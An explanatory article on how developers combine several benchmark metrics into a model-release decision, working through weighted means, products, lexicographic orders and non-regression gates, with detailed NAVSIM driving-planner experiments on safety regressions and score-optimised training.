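# Whether average benchmark gains can justify releasing an AI model that gets worse on safety-critical metrics

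## How several metrics are combined into one release decision

AI developers often replace their models. To decide whether to replace the model in use (the incumbent) with a proposed new version (the candidate), a developer runs both on the same test cases and scores the results on several metrics. For a language model, these may include coding, mathematics, factual accuracy and the refusal of dangerous requests. For software that plans a self-driving car's path, they may include collisions, progress along the route and passenger comfort.

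The release decision is easy if the candidate does at least as well as the incumbent on every metric. It is harder if the candidate scores higher on average but lower on a critical metric, meaning one that the developer declared in advance to track serious harm. A drop on a critical metric from incumbent to candidate is a regression. Whether the average gain can justify release despite a regression depends on values and evidence. But the developer first needs a rule for combining the metrics into a yes or no, and different rules can give different answers on the same numbers.

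A developer usually averages over test cases to get each metric, and then over metrics to get an aggregate score. Either step can hide a loss. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, divide the test data into predefined slices, such as one language or one group of customers. For each slice, they subtract the incumbent's expected score from the candidate's. The average of these differences can be positive even if the candidate scores lower than the incumbent on some slices.

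Developers still average metrics, and they have decent reasons to. A single number produces a ranking, and anyone can check how it was calculated. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026), a paper from the field that studies choices with several conflicting criteria, attributes the popularity of weighted sums to their intuitive structure and computational tractability. It also cites Stewart's 1995 simulations, in which the rankings from more elaborate models stayed stable when he approximated them with simple sums. But those results concern rankings in general, while a release decision depends on how one pair of options compares when the criteria disagree.

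Information may be lost even before the scores are averaged. Peter Fishburn pointed out in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories* (1977) that replacing an option with its list of scores assumes that two options with the same list are equally good. That assumption can fail when two driving planners have the same collision rate but hit quite different things.

### Weighted means and the price of harm

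A compensatory rule is one under which a large enough gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another. The weighted mean is the standard case:

M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a score, each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

In an invented example, a candidate model gains 4 points on each of three metrics and loses 3 on a fourth, which is safety-critical. With equal weights, the mean rises by (4 + 4 + 4 − 3) / 4 = 2.25 points, so the candidate would pass a release rule based on the mean. If the critical metric instead has a share w of the total weight and the other three split the rest equally, the mean changes by 4(1 − w) − 3w = 4 − 7w, which is positive whenever w is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. Even if the critical metric had half of the total weight, three times as much as any other, the mean would still rise by half a point.

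*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) proves that a weight in a weighted sum is an exchange rate between metrics and cannot be a measure of importance, which is how most people read it. If an option loses one unit on metric j, the total drops by the weight of j. Each unit gained on another metric r adds the weight of r, so the gain on r that exactly cancels the loss is the weight of j divided by the weight of r. This ratio is the same at every level of the scores. When j tracks harm, the ratio is the amount of gain on r that offsets one unit of added harm, and the classic objection to weighted-sum rules is that they allow this trade.

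The trade-off that a set of weights implies also depends on the units. In Munda and Nardo's hypothetical index of sustainability, a loss of one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of national income. Restating income per head turns the same trade-off into 100 euros, so the weights have to change even though nobody has changed their mind about species. Rescaling every variable to a common range does not fix this. AI testing has the same problem. If a model's refusal rate on dangerous requests drops from 99 to 96 percent, the metric falls by 3 points, but the failure rate quadruples.

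Munda and Nardo hold that only one method yields weights with a clear meaning. The decision maker takes two options that differ on two metrics, adjusts one score until the options seem equally good, and repeats this for other pairs of metrics. For a language model, the decision maker would have to judge how many points of coding performance are worth one point of refusals. Munda and Nardo suspect that people base weights on importance instead mainly because such questions are hard to answer. The method also requires scores without uncertainty, and benchmark results always have some.

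The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that equal weights are still weights, and that a dimension with more indicators gets a larger total weight. This matters for AI benchmarks because capability tests are plentiful. If nine capability metrics and one critical metric are weighted equally, a rise of 4 points on each of the nine will outweigh any fall of less than 36 points on the critical metric.

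Defenders of weighting metrics can fairly reply that every release policy gives harm some weight, and that a developer who declines to state the weight has only hidden it. That seems right, but it supports choosing the weight deliberately, not taking an equal-weight mean of whatever benchmarks were available.

### Why multiplying does not remove the trade-off

Another idea is to multiply the scores. The weighted product raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

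P = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

*PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on rules for combining criteria, observes that a weighted product is zero if any criterion with a positive weight scores zero. This appears to protect safety.

Multiplying the scores protects the critical metric very little when the scores are far from zero. Suppose all four metrics in the invented example start at 80, then three rise to 84 and the critical one falls to 77. With equal weights, the product (here the geometric mean) rises from 80 to about 82.2, while the ordinary mean rises to 82.25. The critical metric would have to lose about 10.9 points to cancel the gains in the geometric mean, compared with 12 in the ordinary mean. If the critical metric had started at 10, the same 3-point loss would have lowered the geometric mean despite the other gains. But safety metrics on released systems tend to be near the top of their scales,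 where a loss of a few points is proportionally small and barely lowers the product.

The United Nations Development Programme faced a version of this problem with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 it switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean so that the three would no longer be perfect substitutes. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculated the trade-offs in the new formula. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, a year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person, so a policy that raised that income by $0.52 and shortened the average life by a year would have raised the country's score. The new formula lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion's *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) argues that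 a different formula could have avoided most of this while still allowing some substitution, so his objection is to unexamined trade-offs, which he wants made explicit.

Some benchmarks mix the two forms. NAVSIM, which tests driving planners on recorded traffic, scores each scenario with a formula that Wu (2026), in *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, sets out:

score = collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

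The first two terms are 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise. Time-to-collision checks whether the car kept a safe margin from other road users. *WA-JEPA* (2026), which presents a planner tested on this benchmark, explains that one violation reduces the score to zero, while safety margin, comfort and progress trade off against one another. Margin and progress have the same weight, so a gain in one offsets an equal loss in the other. A violation zeroes only the score for its own scenario. In an average over 1,000 scenarios, one new collision lowers the result by at most 0.001, and a gain of just over 0.001 in each of the other 999 is enough to offset it.

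The OECD handbook concludes that neither the sum nor the product is suitable if an analyst decides that economic growth cannot compensate for environmental damage.

### Priority orders and gates

A non-compensatory rule prevents gains on some metrics from offsetting a loss on another. The oldest kind is the lexical or lexicographic order, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) describes the procedure as comparing two options on the most important attribute, preferring whichever is better there, and moving to the second attribute only if they tie. With safety in first place, the invented candidate loses on the first comparison, so its three gains are never considered.

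A lexicographic preference differs from a weighted mean with a very heavy weight on safety, because no amount of the second good makes up for a loss of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* records the economist Gérard Debreu's proof that no standard utility function can represent such a preference.

A non-compensatory rule does not necessarily put safety first. In *Noncompensatory Preferences*, Fishburn (1976) calls a preference non-compensatory if it depends only on which attributes favour each option, and not on the size of the advantage. A majority vote among metrics meets that definition, and it would release the invented candidate by three votes to one. Majority votes can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. By Fishburn's theorem, if every metric has at least three distinguishable levels, a developer who wants to ignore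 the size of gains and losses and still rank models consistently must rank them lexicographically.

This rule has consequences that are hard to accept, and Fishburn himself thought non-compensatory preferences "probably much less common than compensatory ones". A candidate that gained 40 points on three metrics would fail if it lost a hundredth of a point on the critical one. A gain of a hundredth of a point on safety would also outweigh any losses on the other metrics, however large. Exact ties are rare on a finely measured metric, so the other metrics would almost never affect the decision. The rule could also reduce safety when the gains themselves prevent harm. If people consult a model about medicines, better factual accuracy may protect more of them than a tiny improvement in refusal rate, but a strict order that put refusal rate first would ignore that benefit.

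Thresholds soften the rule. *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (2017) gives an example in which cars are graded on cost, acceleration, braking and road holding. A car priced at 15,335 euros is under the 15,500 limit for an "excellent" price, and a price of 10,000 would earn it no extra credit. The same car misses the limit for "good" acceleration by 0.2 seconds and is graded only "average". Thresholds therefore limit how much a surplus on one criterion can offset a weakness on another, but a small difference near a limit can change the grade.

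A non-compensation gate applies this to the change between two versions. In Wu's formulation, a developer may claim a reliable improvement only if

change in aggregate score ≥ η, and change in each critical metric ≥ −ε

The first number, η (eta), is the minimum meaningful effect, the smallest aggregate gain that counts as an improvement. The second, ε (epsilon), is the tolerance, the largest fall in a critical metric that the rule allows. Each critical metric can have its own tolerance. Wu wants the tolerances fixed before anyone sees the deciding results, as do Zhang and colleagues. Otherwise, a team that knows its candidate fell by 3 points on a critical metric will find it easy to believe that 3 points is tolerable.

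Online businesses use a similar gate when they test product changes. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a rule under which a change ships only if at least one success metric improves and every "guardrail" metric passes a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is smaller than the tolerance.

With η set at 1 point, the invented candidate fares as follows. The product row again assumes that all four metrics start at 80.

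| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | +2.25 points | Release |
| Mean, half the weight on the critical metric | +0.5 points | Release |
| Product, equal weights | about +2.2 points | Release |
| Majority of metrics | 3 to 1 | Release |
| Lexical order, critical metric first | −3 on the first comparison | Keep incumbent |
| Gate, ε = 1 | −3 is beyond the tolerance | Keep incumbent |
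| Gate, ε = 3 | −3 is just within the tolerance | Release |

The last two rows show that a gate still requires a value judgement, but moves it from the weights to the tolerance. Losses within ε do not block a release as long as the aggregate clears η, and gains on some metrics in the aggregate can still offset losses on others, which supports the remark in *PEJWAK* that compensation is not all-or-nothing. Under a weighted mean, the acceptable harm grows with the size of the gain, whereas a gate caps it at ε however good the other results are. The cap applies to each release separately, so ten successive releases that each lose 1 point can lose 10 points in total unless the developer also sets a fixed floor.

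### What a passed rule entitles a developer to say

Wu calls the gate "a claim policy, not a real-world safety certificate", a distinction that is easy to forget once a candidate has passed. A claim policy is a rule about what a developer may say based on given benchmark evidence. A statistical certificate bounds the probability of wrongly passing a harmful candidate. Zhang and colleagues stress that this bound holds only for the metrics, slices and data distribution tested, and does not cover individual outputs, undiscovered slices or later shifts in the data. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and benchmark results can be at most part of it.

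## A driving planner with a higher score and worse time-to-collision

Wu's gate comes from a September 2026 preprint that reports a series of experiments on one self-driving planner. In the most informative one, the candidate scored slightly higher overall than the incumbent but more often left too little time to avoid a crash. Both scores came from the NAVSIM benchmark, and the result is hard to interpret without knowing what NAVSIM measures.

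### How NAVSIM scores a planned path

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) built the *NAVSIM* benchmark from recordings of real traffic. In each scene, the planner receives sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It then commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along this path while all other road users repeat what they did in the recording. The simulation is called "non-reactive" because nobody brakes or swerves in response to the car.

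The simulator then supplies the five terms of the score formula given earlier. Hitting a static object sets the collision term to 0.5 instead of 0. The three terms in the weighted mean work as follows:

- Progress is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could cover without crashing or leaving the road.
- Time-to-collision is 0 if, at any moment, the car would hit another vehicle within a set time by keeping its speed and direction.
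- Comfort checks acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, against fixed limits.

The subscores have weights of 5, 5 and 2, so a scene loses 5/12 of full marks for a failed time-to-collision check and 2/12 for a failed comfort check. The benchmark score is the average over all scenes. Dauner and colleagues considered the weights robust because the top three entries in their 2024 competition kept their places under equal weights. They also expected that the field might later need to combine the subscores differently.

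### A small gain and 95 more failed safety margins

Wu used a planner based on the one from *Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The planner proposes many paths for each scene, and a learned scorer picks one. Wu compared the officially released version (the incumbent) with a modified version (the candidate), scene by scene, on all 12,146 scenes of the standard test set.

| Metric | Incumbent | Candidate | Change | Change × 12,146 scenes |
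|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | 0.937 | 0.937 | +0.000444 | +5.4 |
| Progress | 0.914 | 0.921 | +0.00666 | +80.9 |
| Drivable area | 0.982 | 0.985 | +0.00239 | +29.0 |
| Collision | 0.991 | 0.989 | −0.00218 | −26.5 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.963 | 0.955 | −0.00782 | −95.0 |
| Driving direction | 0.947 | 0.944 | −0.00276 | −33.5 |
| Comfort | 0.999 | 0.999 | −0.000165 | −2.0 |

Time-to-collision is either 0 or 1 in each scene, so the last column shows that the candidate failed this check in 95 more scenes than the incumbent. The failure rate was about 3.7 percent for the incumbent and about 4.5 percent for the candidate, roughly a fifth higher. The gain in the aggregate score is equivalent to about five scenes going from zero to full marks. Both versions would show 93.7 on a leaderboard that rounds scores out of 100 to one decimal place.

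Wu estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the scene-by-scene differences. The 95 percent interval for the aggregate change runs from −0.00179 to 0.00277, so the candidate could be slightly better or slightly worse overall. Testing the two planners on separate sets of 12,146 scenes, instead of the same scenes, would make the interval about twice as wide because scores vary widely between scenes. For the planner in *SUV* (2026), the standard deviation is 17.84 points out of 100.

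Wu gives each claim of improvement one of three verdicts. A claim passes if the estimate is positive and every applicable check succeeds. It fails if the evidence is comparable but at least one check fails. It is indeterminate if something needed for the judgement is missing.

The candidate's aggregate score rose, but Wu had not fixed the minimum meaningful effect, η, for this comparison in advance, so there is no way to tell whether the rise was meaningful. The candidate fails the condition on critical metrics because its time-to-collision got worse and Wu set the tolerance, ε, to zero. The rule requires both conditions, so this failure is enough to reject the claim of a reliable improvement.

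Wu then varied the thresholds to see how much the verdict depended on them. The claim passes only if η is at most 0.000444 and ε is at least 0.00782. A developer would have to treat five scenes' worth of score as a meaningful gain and 95 more failed safety margins as a negligible loss, and it seems very unlikely that anyone would choose those thresholds beforehand.

The missing η therefore matters less than it might seem. The gain of 0.000444 is below the minimum gains of 0.0005 and 0.002 that Wu set in two of the other experiments. It is also too small for the benchmark to distinguish from zero, since the interval extends about 0.0023 either side of the estimate, five times the size of the gain. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of scenes, so detecting a gain this small would take about 26 times as many scenes, or some 320,000.

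A minimum meaningful effect can also rule out gains that are distinguishable from zero but very small. Another of Wu's candidates gained 0.000115 on 512 scenes, with an interval from 0.0000219 to 0.000245. The gain came from only eight scenes, of which seven improved and one got worse. It was below the 0.0005 Wu had required for moving to a larger test, so the candidate went no further.

### Compensation across scenes

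NAVSIM's multiplication prevents progress from making up for a collision in the same scene, but a small gain in progress across other scenes can offset it. With 12,146 scenes, a new collision in a scene that would otherwise have earned full marks lowers the benchmark score by about 0.00008. Progress makes up 5/12 of the weighted mean, so a rise of about 0.0002 in average progress cancels the collision. At this rate, the progress that Wu's candidate gained could offset more than 30 such collisions.

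Published results for other planners show the same trade-off. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores out of 100 for many of them. Among those trained on the standard data, WA-JEPA has the best collision score (99.5) and time-to-collision score (97.7), but its progress score is 85.0 and its aggregate only 91.8. Drive-JEPA scores lower on both safety metrics but reaches an aggregate of 93.7 because its progress score is 91.4. Rao and colleagues' own planner extends an earlier one, ChainFlow-VLA. On the standard data, the extension raised the aggregate from 94.8 to 95.1, while time-to-collision fell from 97.2 to 96.8 and the collision score stayed the same.

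The best version in that paper scores 95.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. The humans had perfect scores for collisions, drivable area and time-to-collision, but only 87.5 for progress. The planner scored 99.3, 99.1 and 97.4 on the three safety metrics and 93.4 for progress. So it outscores people by getting further along the route, despite failing safety checks in scenes that people drove without failing any. The comparison is a little unfair to the planner, because Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, and a failure on any of the three safety metrics would have put the human below that threshold.

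The formula omits driving direction, so the candidate's drop on that metric did not affect its aggregate score. Such omissions matter more when developers train planners on the score, a practice that Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examine in *When the Score Becomes the Target*.

Wu's rule prevents better progress from offsetting collisions, but because it uses the average of each critical metric, gains in some scenes can still cancel losses in others on the same metric. The net increase of 95 time-to-collision failures could mean 95 new failures and no repairs, or more than 500 new failures and about 450 repairs. If a candidate started failing in 300 scenes at junctions and stopped failing in 300 on open roads, the average would not change, and the candidate would pass the rule on this metric even at zero tolerance. A developer would have to score junctions separately to notice the new failures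 there.

### Why the component averages do not reproduce the score

A reader might try to check Wu's aggregate by putting the averages from the table into the formula. For the incumbent, this gives

0.991 × 0.982 × (5 × 0.914 + 5 × 0.963 + 2 × 0.999) / 12 ≈ 0.923

The reported score is 0.937. Adding Wu's exact changes to the incumbent's averages and recalculating also gives the wrong direction of change, a fall of about 0.0003 when the real average rose by 0.0004.

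Both figures are correct. *PlanWAM* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores each scene before averaging, so combining the component averages need not give the same result. The average of products equals the product of averages only when the factors are uncorrelated, and driving failures tend to occur together.

Suppose a planner causes collisions in 5 scenes out of 100, fails the time-to-collision check in 5, and is otherwise perfect. If these are the same 5 scenes, they score 0, the other 95 score 1, and the average is 0.950. If they are different scenes, 5 score 0, another 5 score 7/12, and the average is about 0.929. The component averages are the same in both cases, but the overall score is higher when the failures overlap because failing the time-to-collision check can't lower a scene's score that is already 0.

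An aggregate score can therefore rise without any component improving, if the failures are concentrated in fewer scenes. In Wu's comparison, the component averages alone would predict a small fall in the aggregate, so the reported rise depends on how the changes were spread across scenes.

Rounding makes the shortcut worse, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to rounded averages. With the three-digit figures for both planners, the candidate appears to gain about 0.0005, which is close to the true gain only by coincidence. Anyone reviewing a release on this benchmark needs the scene-level results, which Wu published with the preprint.

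### Gains that disappeared in larger tests

In another experiment, Wu further trained a candidate planner to predict how a scene would develop, then compared it with a fixed earlier version on increasingly large portions of the test set.

| Scenes | Change in aggregate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 512 | +0.00909 | 0.000744 to 0.0177 |
| First 2,048 | +0.00250 | −0.000311 to 0.00527 |
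| All 12,146 | −0.000664 | −0.00248 to 0.00121 |

A developer who stopped at 512 scenes could have announced a statistically significant gain of almost one point out of 100. On the full set, the estimate was slightly negative, as was the estimate against the official version (−0.000220). The averages imply that the first 512 scenes supplied about nine-tenths of the total gain over the first 2,048, and that scores on the remaining 10,098 scenes fell by about 0.0013 on average. Wu treats the full run as a diagnosis rather than a clean final test because results on the smaller portions had influenced the decision to run it.

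Improvements inside the planner are even weaker evidence. In one test, the scorer's error in predicting the subscores fell from 0.705 to 0.530, but the average score of the paths it picked also fell, from 0.963 to 0.961. A planner follows only its top-rated path, so better predictions help only if they change which path comes top, and change it for the better. Wu writes this as

ΔJ = ρ × μ

where ΔJ is the average change in score, ρ is the share of scenes in which the choice of path changes, and μ is the average change in score in those scenes. One adjusted scorer changed 4 choices in 64 scenes, so ρ was 0.0625. The average effect of a change was 0.00170, which makes an overall gain of 0.000106. Three of the four changes made no difference to the score, so a single scene produced the whole gain.

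That scorer came from a much larger search. Wu trained 216 versions, two per setting with different random seeds, and evaluated each at four points in training, which gave 432 configurations after pairing the seeds. To pass, a configuration had to improve the score on both halves of the 64 validation scenes with both seeds, and to gain at least 0.002 on average. Four configurations had a positive average gain, but none passed. The largest average gain was 0.000112, and all of it came from one half of the scenes with one seed.

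A paper that reported only the best of the 432 would seem to have found an improvement. But 64 scenes is a small sample, and the test was demanding. Picking the best available path in every scene would have added only 0.0125, and the test required about a sixth of that. The search is good evidence that none of these adjustments had a large, repeatable benefit, but it cannot exclude small ones.

### Whether zero tolerance punishes noise

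With a tolerance of zero, any fall in a critical metric, however small, blocks the claim. Suppose a candidate is as good as the incumbent, and each of five critical metrics is equally likely to come out slightly higher or slightly lower. If the five vary independently, at least one will fall in 31 out of 32 tests on average. Real driving metrics are correlated, so the true rate will differ, but a rule this strict will still reject many harmless updates.

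It is less clear that this happened to Wu's candidate. The preprint's main text gives an interval for the aggregate but none for the falls in the components, which is a serious gap because the verdict rests on those falls. But the published averages limit how large the noise could be. For a pass-or-fail metric, the standard error of the net change is roughly the square root of the number of scenes in which the two planners got different results. The incumbent failed the time-to-collision check in about 450 scenes and the candidate in about 545. If they never failed in the same scene, their results differed in about 995 scenes, the most possible. The standard error would then be about 32 scenes, putting the net fall of 95 three standard errors from zero. If they failed in some of the same scenes, the standard error would be smaller and the fall clearer.

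The fall in the collision score equals 26.5 scenes and is about 1.7 standard errors from zero in the worst case, so the averages cannot show whether it was due to chance. The fall in comfort equals two scenes and is indistinguishable from chance under any assumption. If comfort had been the only metric to fall, a zero-tolerance rule would have rejected the candidate because of noise.

These calculations, like Wu's own intervals, assume that scenes are independent. But many scenes come from the same drive and resemble one another, and Wu's files do not identify the drives. Rao and colleagues dealt with this problem for some of their intervals by resampling whole driving logs. If the resemblance between scenes made the variance about 2.4 times larger, the fall in time-to-collision would no longer be distinguishable from zero in the worst case.

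Scores also vary between training runs of the same planner. Dauner and colleagues trained one planner three times, changing only the random seed. Between the first and second runs, the aggregate rose from 83.3 to 84.0, time-to-collision fell from 94.2 to 92.8, and the collision score fell from 98.0 to 97.7. Changing the seed alone therefore produced the same pattern as in Wu's comparison, with a larger fall in time-to-collision. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports five training runs of another planner, with aggregates from 92.2 to 92.9 and a standard deviation of 0.29 points. Wu's gain was 0.044 points on the same scale.

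How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. Comparing one trained copy with another cannot show that a new training method produces better planners, because the difference could come from the random seeds. But a developer releases a particular copy, and passengers get its worse time-to-collision even if an unlucky seed caused it. Testing the same copy again adds no benchmark noise, as six repeated evaluations in *SUV* gave identical scores to two decimal places. For a release decision, the main statistical question is therefore whether the fall would persist in new scenes. Non-inferiority tests are a better way to answer it than a ban on any observed fall.

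Zero tolerance has another drawback that more data would not remove. Wu's candidate stayed within the drivable area in 29 more scenes than the incumbent, which is also a safety improvement. The rule does not let this improvement offset the fall in the collision score, so it could in principle reject a planner that would hurt fewer people. That argument is weak for this candidate, since it also failed 95 more time-to-collision checks. To decide such a case properly, a developer would need to know how severe the failures were, but NAVSIM gives a scene zero whether the car hits a pedestrian or drives off an empty road.

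Wu acknowledges assembling the full framework after the experiments. The safety conditions in the individual experiments predate their results, so zero tolerance was probably not invented to reject this candidate, but Wu knew the results when deciding which rules to combine. The evidence also covers only one family of planners on one benchmark. Gains on some metrics can offset losses on others in any averaged score, but it is unknown how often the rule would catch a dangerous update or block a good one. Wu does not claim that the rejected candidate is unsafe on real roads, and a four-second simulation with traffic that cannot react could not show that.

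## Driving planners trained to raise the benchmark score

Many developers now train planners directly on the NAVSIM score. They usually start with imitation learning, in which the planner copies recorded human driving. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the planner proposes paths, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to propose paths like the high-scoring ones. The imitation-trained planner is the incumbent, and the planner that has also had reinforcement learning is the candidate. Because the candidate was trained to raise the aggregate score, a rise is expected and is weak evidence on its own of better driving.

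In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared published planners before and after such optimisation, without retraining them. They looked for changes in driving that barely affect the score. A change can have little effect because the formula omits that behaviour, because the change does not cross a pass-or-fail threshold, or because the simulated car smooths out a jerky path before the benchmark scores it.

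### Driving against traffic

The original NAVSIM formula gives driving direction no weight. To test the effect of this omission, Zhu and colleagues constructed pairs of paths with the same speeds. One path followed the route, and the other ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side, into oncoming lanes. They kept 42 pairs in which both paths avoided collisions, stayed within the drivable area, made nearly equal progress, and had identical time-to-collision and comfort scores. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.80 metres against traffic, yet the mean scores for the two sets of paths differed by only 0.000019.

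The selection required the other terms to match, so the test shows that wrong-way driving can go unpenalized, but not how often it does. On a busy road, a car in the oncoming lane would often fail the collision or time-to-collision check. Zhu and colleagues also recalculated the scores with direction included. The wrong-way paths scored 0.278 lower on average when direction had a weight of 5, the same as progress, and 0.797 lower when it multiplied the score, as the collision term does.

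The next table shows how results on NAVSIM's standard test set changed after reinforcement learning. The revised score adds checks for direction and lane keeping, and more comfort checks. History comfort applies the comfort limits to the car's recorded past movement and simulated future movement together. An asterisk marks changes that failed at least one of the study's statistical checks.

| Planner | Original score | Revised score | Direction | Lane keeping | History comfort |
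|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.042 | +0.019 | −0.013 | −0.058 | −0.006 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.035 | +0.017 | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.026 | +0.019 | −0.001* | −0.012 | −0.004 |
| DiffusionDrive | +0.029 | +0.003* | −0.013 | −0.020 | −0.093 |
| NoRD | +0.108 | +0.097 | +0.017 | +0.014 | +0.021 |

A planner fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds. ReCogDrive-2B failed in 14 percent of scenes before the training and almost 20 percent afterwards, an increase of about 700 scenes. DiffusionDrive's failure rate on history comfort rose from 1.6 to 10.9 percent. The planner clearly improved on the original score, but its gain on the revised score was too small to distinguish from zero.

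NoRD shows that training on an incomplete score does not have to damage what the score omits. Its score rose more than any other planner's in the table, and most of its other measures improved too. NoRD started from a much lower score (0.738, compared with 0.863 for ReCogDrive-2B), which left more room for everything to improve. It also picks its paths from a fixed set derived from human driving, which may have kept the other measures from getting worse, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

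Some of these regressions are more serious than others. Drifting from the centre of the lane or braking harshly may never hurt anyone, but driving against traffic is dangerous even if it causes no collision in a four-second test.

There is also some evidence that adding a behaviour to the target protects that behaviour. TOAD searches for a path with a higher predicted score before the car moves, without changing the planner's weights. On 450 difficult scenes, one round of search on the original formula raised the actual score of the top-rated path by 0.008 but lowered its direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. When TOAD searched on a formula that included direction, the direction score of the paths it finally chose rose slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

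### Changes within the comfort limits

Planners almost never reach the limits in NAVSIM's comfort check. The planners that Zhu and colleagues tested on the standard set failed it in 410 of 291,504 evaluations in total, or 0.14 percent. In the difficult scenes, the two DiffusionDrive versions and the human drivers averaged only about a third of the limit on the measurement where they came closest to it. A planner could therefore drive much more harshly without losing points. No planner can fail one of the six measurements, sideways acceleration, because its simulated value is always zero.

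So many different paths get the same top score. Zhu and colleagues examined 800 candidate paths from the newer version of DiffusionDrive in each of the 450 difficult scenes. In 274 scenes, more than one path tied for first place, about 147 on average. Planned sideways acceleration among the tied paths ranged from 0.98 to 6.29 metres per second squared, and the score does not favour the gentler ones.

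Reinforcement learning can worsen a measurement without pushing it past the threshold for failure. On nuPlan, another driving benchmark, it raised the score of a planner called Plan-R1 by 0.034. The average peak in forward jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes, rose by 18 percent, from 0.765 to 0.901 metres per second cubed, but the pass-or-fail comfort score showed no clear change. Missing this increase probably did little harm, because both averages are well below 4.13, NAVSIM's limit on the same quantity.

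When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comfort check with three continuous measures, DiffusionDrive's newer version still ranked above the older one, keeping between 65 and 98 percent of its lead. The check's threshold had hidden a real loss in comfort, but the loss was fairly small compared with the gains elsewhere.

The pass-or-fail check on time-to-collision is more worrying because a planner can cut its safety margins from generous to barely sufficient without lowering its score. A gate on time-to-collision would catch the 95 extra failures in Wu's comparison, but it would miss margins that narrowed in scenes that still passed.

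### Gains that depend on how the car follows the path

In NAVSIM, a simulated controller steers a simplified car along the planner's requested path, and the benchmark scores the resulting movement rather than the path itself. The controller smooths out much of the path's roughness. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak requested acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the average peak acceleration in the executed motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

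Zhu and colleagues tested this directly by smoothing the paths from DiffusionDrive's newer version. In the difficult scenes, smoothing removed 70 percent of the jitter in the car's planned heading and changed the average score by −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. The jitter may not matter if the real car has a similar controller, and Zhu and colleagues accept that the benchmark is not at fault when a controller makes a planner work well. But the score then measures the planner and controller together.

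They tested whether the gains hold under a different controller by running planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that produces new camera images as the car moves. Each planner made a new plan every half-second for four seconds. The 288 scenes came from situations in which another planner had failed. In one condition, the car used NAVSIM's controller to follow each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. Each entry below is the optimised version's score minus the earlier version's or, for TOAD, the score with search minus the score without it.

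| Planner | Change with NAVSIM's controller | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

With the controller, reinforcement learning reduced from 66 to 27 the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road. With playback, it increased the number from 26 to 111. A gate that allows no increase in this number would pass the candidate in the first condition and block it in the second, although the planner, the starting scenes and the metric are the same.

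Under playback, most of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans had the car slowing down, but each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment, by 2.17 metres per second on average. With the controller, the average increase was 0.58. In one scene, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road. When the simulator executed only the first plan, without replanning, the choice between controller and playback changed the trained planner's score by 0.005. The reversal therefore seems to come from repeated replanning, though Zhu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause.

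A real car cannot follow every requested movement exactly, as it does in playback, so the results with the controller are probably the better guide to real driving. As in NAVSIM, other traffic did not react. Still, the reversals mean that a developer who changes the controller needs to retest the planner, even if the planner has not changed.

### What the revised NAVSIM score still trades away

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the revised score and a two-stage test. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives its terms and weights, which amount to:

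score = collision × drivable area × direction × traffic lights × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

Extended comfort compares the movements that result from successive plans, and the planner fails if they differ too much. In the second stage, the planner faces computer-generated follow-up scenes near where its first path ended. The benchmark averages the follow-up scores, giving more weight to scenes closer to that endpoint, and multiplies the result by the first-stage score. Cao and colleagues found that this method predicts the results of full simulation better than the best earlier method without repeated replanning (R² of 0.8 compared with 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

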